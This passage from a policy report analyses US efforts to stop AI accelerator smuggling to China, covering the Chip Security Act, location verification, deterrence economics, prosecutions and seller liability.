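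The draft would also let the department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply this information. That would give a chip register a clear legal basis.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Members then wanted to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed the bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). At a hearing the same day, Jensen Huang told Scott that he believed people were smuggling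 computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence package, and Bloomberg expected its text within days. As of 5 December 2026 the Act was not yet law, and the negotiators could still change its wording before both chambers vote.

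### Is it feasible?

The chip industry's main public objection has been practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said they could implement the measures, and recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. But 18 days after the interview,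 Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for a group of foreign customers, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the technology infeasible.

The association's argument is stronger for older chips. A firmware update might bring H100s and H200s into the system, but only if their owners install it, and the owners of smuggled chips won't. The Act would cover chips exported after its rules take effect, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands already in China.

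Tech Policy Press argued that real-time tracking is unworkable at scale without a vast system and reliable international cooperation, because chips sit inside servers and other layers of infrastructure. The concern about infrastructure now looks wrong, since a landmark needs no information about the building around the chip, and Nvidia's software already runs on over 100,000 chips. International cooperation is still a problem, because an alert about a missing server in Malaysia is of little use if nobody there will let an officer in.

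AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even imperfect location checks would give BIS an early signal of where to look, which matters because the agency has few officers. That is persuasive as long as BIS has enough people to follow up the signals. The DEA's ARCOS database also produced early signals, and hardly anyone acted on them.

### The dispute over back doors

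China's government has treated location checks as a security threat. Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that in late July 2025 it summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the weaker H20 chip. The following week a senior American official confirmed that Washington was discussing changes to the chips' software or hardware. Chow reported that when members of Congress tried to add the bills to the defence package in July 2026, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains.

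Nvidia responded to the 2025 dispute with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's security, and a kill switch lets someone else disable it. Nvidia argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find any such feature. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip within about a year, and the government abandoned it soon afterwards.

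Supporters reply that the bill requires none of these things. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This overstates the clause it relies on, which says that nothing in the Act may be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The clause would not stop the Commerce Department from using other powers to impose such a mechanism. Customers also had some reason for suspicion because the original bill asked the department to study ways of changing what illegally acquired chips can do, though the July 2025 draft appears to have dropped that request.

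Still, a location check gives much less access than a back door would. The landmark receives the chip's identity and measures how long it took to answer. It gets no access to the customer's data or models, and it can't change how the chip runs. The software that carries out the check could have bugs, like any software that accepts messages from outside. Nvidia has said that Fleet Intelligence can read information but not control the hardware, and that the company would publish the source code of the part customers install. Independent experts could then look for anything hidden in that part, but not in the firmware underneath it.

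Beijing's motives are probably mixed. It has wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips since well before the H20 dispute, and a security scare helps with that. But the fear of American surveillance is also reasonable, because US officials have hidden trackers in server shipments. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve trust in American technology elsewhere, and a data-centre operator in Malaysia or Brazil may well dislike reporting to a company in California.

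The dispute matters for licensed sales to China. Both the July 2025 draft and the committee version apply to every covered chip that a company exports, including those Washington has allowed into China. About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. If chips in later shipments had to respond to American landmark servers from inside Chinese data centres, Beijing would have a new reason to refuse them. The Commerce Department could avoid that by accepting another mechanism for these sales, such as on-site inventories, but Chinese officials would then control inspectors' access.

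## Penalties, liability and the odds of being caught

A missed location check or a failed inspection deters a smuggler only if it is likely to lead to a penalty larger than the profit. Smuggling accelerators earns large profits, so the odds of being caught and the penalty both have to be high.

### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler makes a profit M on each shipment that gets through. If agents catch the shipment, the smuggler loses goods that cost L and pays a penalty worth F. With a chance p of getting caught, the average gain per shipment is:

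(1 − p) × M − p × (L + F)

Smuggling breaks even when this is zero:

p = M / (M + L + F)

If goods cost 1 and sell in China for 1.5, a smuggler gains 0.5 (M) on each shipment that gets through and loses 1 (L) on each one caught. Without a penalty, the smuggler breaks even when agents catch one shipment in three (0.5 ÷ 1.5). A penalty of twice the goods' cost lowers the break-even rate to about 14% (0.5 ÷ 3.5).

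| Resale price of goods that cost 1 | Goods lost, no penalty | Goods lost and a penalty of 2 | Penalty of 2 after the goods are sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The last column covers a smuggler caught only after the buyer has paid. By then the smuggler has made the profit and can no longer lose the goods, so the break-even chance is M ÷ F. If a court also confiscates the sale proceeds, the middle column applies instead.

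A penalty of twice the goods' cost is realistic for a company that can pay it. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, $252 million for shipping $126 million worth of machines to China through a Korean subsidiary, as Gerut reports. BIS describes this as the statutory maximum. The markups are also realistic, since the alleged profit in the Taiwanese case was about $250,000 a server, on machines that cost between $300,000 and $500,000.

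Seizures alone may have made that scheme unprofitable. The group would have made about $18.5 million on the 74 servers that reached China, but customs officers stopped the other 56. If the group lost those for good, it lost money overall unless each server had cost less than about $330,000, and B300 servers probably cost more than that.

Seizures hurt accelerator smugglers far more than drug smugglers. A kilogram of cocaine costs roughly $2,000 in Colombia and sells wholesale in the United States for about $28,000. At those prices, seizures alone would have to stop about 93% of shipments to make the trade unprofitable. Accelerator smugglers pay close to full price for their stock, so each seizure costs them most of what the shipment would have sold for.

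Epoch AI's median guess is that a quarter of diversion is detected, which falls between the two break-even figures for a 50% markup. If a quarter of shipments were also seized, a trader who had to pay the penalty would lose money, but one who could avoid it would still profit. Many schemes were discovered after the chips had reached China, so the chance of losing a shipment is probably lower than a quarter.

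### What the model leaves out

The person who pays F is often not the person who earns M. A front company can dissolve with no money left, which moves its owner from the 14% column to the 33% column. Customers may also bear the loss of seized goods. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese firms allegedly wired Janford the money to buy the chips (FDD 2026). A customer who pays in advance and loses one shipment in four pays a third more for each server that arrives, and a Chinese company with few alternatives may accept that.

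Organisers abroad may never stand trial. EconoTimes reports that Steven Chang, the former Super Micro manager in Taiwan, remains at large there, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. China does not extradite its own citizens.

Smugglers also make more than one shipment. If each has a 5% chance of discovery, someone who makes 20 has a 64% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and investigators can then look into the earlier shipments. The risk is lower for a smuggler who plans to stop after three, but anyone who considers only the next shipment will underestimate the total risk.

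Prison is the hardest penalty to put in dollars. Someone who expects to make and keep $2 million would have to value a year of freedom at $8 million for a one-in-four chance of a year in prison to cancel the gain. Few people would make that calculation, and many would refuse any real risk of prison, however much money they could make. But the law cannot rely on that reluctance, because the people who enter the trade are the ones who accept the risk.

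### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of getting caught and doubling the loss have similar effects, but criminologists have found that the chance matters more in practice. Reviewing the research in 2013, Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that certain punishment deters crime than that severe punishment does, and he attributed the effect of certainty mainly to the chance of arrest.

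Two studies show the contrast between the effects of police presence and longer sentences. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions across the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks and hardly changed a block or two away. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending by young offenders in Florida fell by only about 2% when they turned 18, even though they faced much longer sentences from that day.

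The evidence from street crime probably understates how well long sentences would deter chip smugglers. Someone who forges leases for a data centre plans months ahead and might respond more to a long sentence than car thieves and teenagers, who are often impulsive. Research on business crime is a closer guide. In a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that people evaded tax on about 40% of the income that only they reported, and on almost none of the income that an employer or bank also reported. Letters saying that an audit was certain raised declared income more than letters giving a 50% chance of one. A chip register to which both buyer and seller report would provide the same kind of cross-check as an employer's return.

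Price-fixing also resembles smuggling in needing several people to keep a secret. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated that American price-fixers faced at most a 13% to 17% chance of indictment in any year. In 1993 the Justice Department guaranteed leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess. Nathan Miller later estimated that detection rose by about 60% and the formation of new cartels fell by a similar proportion. A smuggling ring with a broker, a warehouse and a freight agent is vulnerable in the same way, which is an argument for rewarding the first member to come forward.

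None of this research measured export smuggling, and nobody has tested how likely chip brokers in Singapore think they are to be caught. But the research suggests that spending on finding diversions will usually deter more smuggling than raising the maximum sentence, particularly when the maximum is already 20 years and judges impose far shorter sentences.

### Outcomes so far

The only prison sentence yet reported for smuggling accelerators is one year and one day. A federal court in California imposed it in June 2026 on a Chinese national for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant was probably one of the two founders of ALX Solutions, whose case is in the same district. The US Department of Justice had accused the pair of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips and said the maximum sentence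 was 20 years.

| Case | Charge or violation | Position in early December 2026 | Money and goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Exporting chips without a licence | Probably the source of the sentence of a year and a day | None announced |
| Hao Global, Houston | Smuggling and unlawful exports | Owner and company pleaded guilty; the owner faces up to 10 years | Over $50 million in hardware and cash seized across Operation Gatekeeper |
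| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Export evasion, smuggling, money laundering | Four people charged | Prosecutors want to confiscate 50 H200s |
| False Thai end users | Conspiracy to smuggle and to break export controls | Three people charged | No chips shipped |
| Super Micro servers | Conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle and defraud the government; Sun also admitted conspiring to obstruct justice | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw not guilty, Chang at large | Two bank accounts frozen |
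| EarthMade, California | Conspiracy, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Owner indicted | None announced |
| Cadence, chip-design software | Exports to Entity List parties in China | Plea agreement and civil settlement, July 2025 | $95 million civil penalty, $45 million in forfeitures |
| Applied Materials, factory equipment | Exports to an Entity List party | Civil settlement, February 2026 | $252 million civil penalty |
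| A European company, factory equipment | Transfer inside China to an Entity List factory | Civil settlement, January 2026 | $1.5 million |

Hao Global could also be fined up to twice its gross gain, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) describes Sun's four counts, and Morrison Foerster describes the Cadence and European settlements.

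The three large civil penalties fell on established sellers of design software or factory equipment that dealt with Chinese customers directly or through subsidiaries. BIS has apparently not fined any chipmaker, server builder or distributor over accelerators that a customer diverted. The people charged in accelerator cases are mostly brokers and small traders, from whom the government can recover little beyond the goods it seizes.

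Older cases show judges can be harsher. An engineer who schemed to send chips with military uses to China received 63 months in prison and a $300,000 fine after a seven-week trial, according to the US Department of Justice's *Engineer Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Prison*. Defendants who plead guilty usually get less, so the two sentences are not directly comparable.

Totals for all export cases look more severe. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment in fiscal 2025, an average of 41 months per conviction. But those convictions include a woman who received 192 months, partly for a cocaine conspiracy, in a case about aircraft exports. A man who conspired to send toxins and chemicals to China got five years' probation. The 53 civil cases that year brought in $108 million, 88% of it from Cadence. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, more than eight for every civil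 penalty.

BIS counted 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 the year before, and total penalties rose from about $16 million to $324 million. A defence lawyer quoted by Gerut said that most investigations take years, so those now under way may not produce charges for several more, which would delay their deterrent effect on other smugglers.

### What a seller has to know

A company that ships a controlled chip to China without the required licence can owe a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. Criminal charges require wilful conduct. A seller whose customer later diverts a lawfully sold chip faces an intermediate standard, and is liable only if it had "knowledge" of the diversion.

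The regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Investigators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS publishes lists of red flags that oblige a seller to ask questions. The ALX Solutions case involved several. According to Morrison Foerster, the company classified controlled chips as low-technology goods, named freight forwarders as the final recipients, and sold to companies with no apparent history of using such hardware. It had also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. BIS guidance from May 2025 adds another red flag, buyers whose data centres lack the power, cooling or space for what they order.

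The standard protects a careful seller whose customer lies convincingly. Its weakness is that each company in the chain checks only the next buyer. A distributor that asks its reseller the right questions and gets plausible answers has complied with the law, and so has a reseller that does the same with its own customer, even as each sale moves the chips closer to China. The November 2026 licence requirement tightens this somewhat, because shipping to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence is now usually a violation whatever the seller believed.

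US rules also don't stop Chinese companies in the United States from buying advanced chips, since a domestic sale is not an export. FDD argues that this limits prosecutors to pursuing the export itself and encourages smuggling from American soil. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the US leasing or reselling chips to firms in South-East Asia. A seller that supplies such a buyer in California needs no licence and has little reason to ask where the servers will go.

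### Nvidia's position in the Senate

Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He blamed the smuggling of the company's chips on a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He also claimed that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview with its own Chris McGuire.

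This is roughly right as a statement of the law, provided Nvidia had no knowledge. Huang's own account of Megaspeed makes that harder to assume after mid-2025. He testified that suspicion began when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-ship list. Megaspeed still received chips, and McGuire names Aivres as a possible source. Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. A no-ship list covers only Nvidia's own sales, and the knowledge standard leaves investigators to decide whether Nvidia also had to ask its other customers if they were supplying Megaspeed.

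McGuire also lists earlier signs. Megaspeed was sold to a Singaporean owner three weeks after Washington extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered firms everywhere. At the time it had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended 2023 with $33 million in assets. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, but together they match the red flags BIS tells sellers to look for. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing.

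Senators from both parties accused Huang of worse than carelessness. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said Huang had lied to the public and to investors, and perhaps to regulators. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, accused him of selling out the country to keep Nvidia's share price high. Huang answered that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". The senators did not learn how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, the figure they most wanted, and McGuire called Huang's answers on it evasive.

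US officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on smuggling two months before the hearing, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and to the board. Reporting to the board matters more, because in the Super Micro case a senior executive allegedly put pressure on compliance staff.

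### Making sellers answer for resale

Other laws already make companies responsible for what their customers or partners do. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries and include a remedy for breaches. Britain's Bribery Act makes a company guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An American law on accelerators could presume that a seller knew of a diversion unless the seller could prove it had checked the buyer's site, power supply and ownership.

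Whether that would deter a seller depends on its profit margin. A seller has already made its money when a diversion comes to light, so the break-even chance of a penalty is its margin divided by the fine, both measured relative to the sale price (M ÷ F). For a server builder with a gross margin of about 10%, as Super Micro has had, a 5% chance of a penalty worth twice the sale would cancel the expected profit. For Nvidia, with a gross margin of around 70%, the chance would have to be 35%. Fines tied to the value of the goods are therefore a strong incentive for builders and distributors but a weak one for Nvidia, which has the best data. Limits on future licences would probably worry Nvidia more.

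American courts may also extend liability through civil lawsuits. Gerut describes a lawsuit in Texas in which Ukrainian citizens want Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser to pay for injuries from Russian weapons containing their components. The companies replied that they had not made the sales and asked the judge to dismiss the case. Drug distributors once made a similar argument about opioids that pharmacies had diverted, and in 2021 the three largest agreed to pay up to $21 billion.

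Under strict liability, a cautious seller might refuse every small buyer in Malaysia, including honest ones, and leave the market to large American cloud companies. McGuire also draws the opposite lesson from Nvidia's record, that the government should rely less on private companies to enforce its controls. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a middle course, in which sellers use software to search company records for hidden Chinese owners before a sale, and accredited auditors check that they did so. They rate both measures as only moderately effective, and the searches cannot show where a chip goes after it is sold.

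### Does enforcement only move the demand?

Critics of the controls argue that enforcement achieves little because a Chinese company that cannot get smuggled chips will rent computing power abroad or buy from Chinese manufacturers. There is good evidence for the renting. Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed show how large such rentals could be.

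For Washington, though, a rented chip is better than a smuggled one. It stays in a country where inspectors may be able to visit, its operator has customer records and a business to lose, and BIS has required a licence for large rentals since November. A later rule could also cut off a Chinese developer's rented access in the middle of a project, whereas a smuggled server in Shenzhen stays there until it wears out.

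Chinese chips are a more serious alternative in the long run. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026. Each has roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed, so the total would be some 470,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled in 2025. Huawei's software is also weaker, so the real gap with Nvidia's chips is wider than the difference in speed.

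But Chinese factories have struggled to make enough advanced chips and memory to meet domestic demand. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, a buyer who loses a smuggled B300 server cannot simply replace it with an Ascend, so stopping the shipment reduces China's total computing capacity by almost as much as the server would have added. Displacement should matter more as Chinese output grows, because extra sales would then pay for extra production. Beijing is already pushing its companies towards domestic chips, as its delays over the licensed H200s show, so stricter enforcement can speed up that shift but is unlikely to be its main cause.
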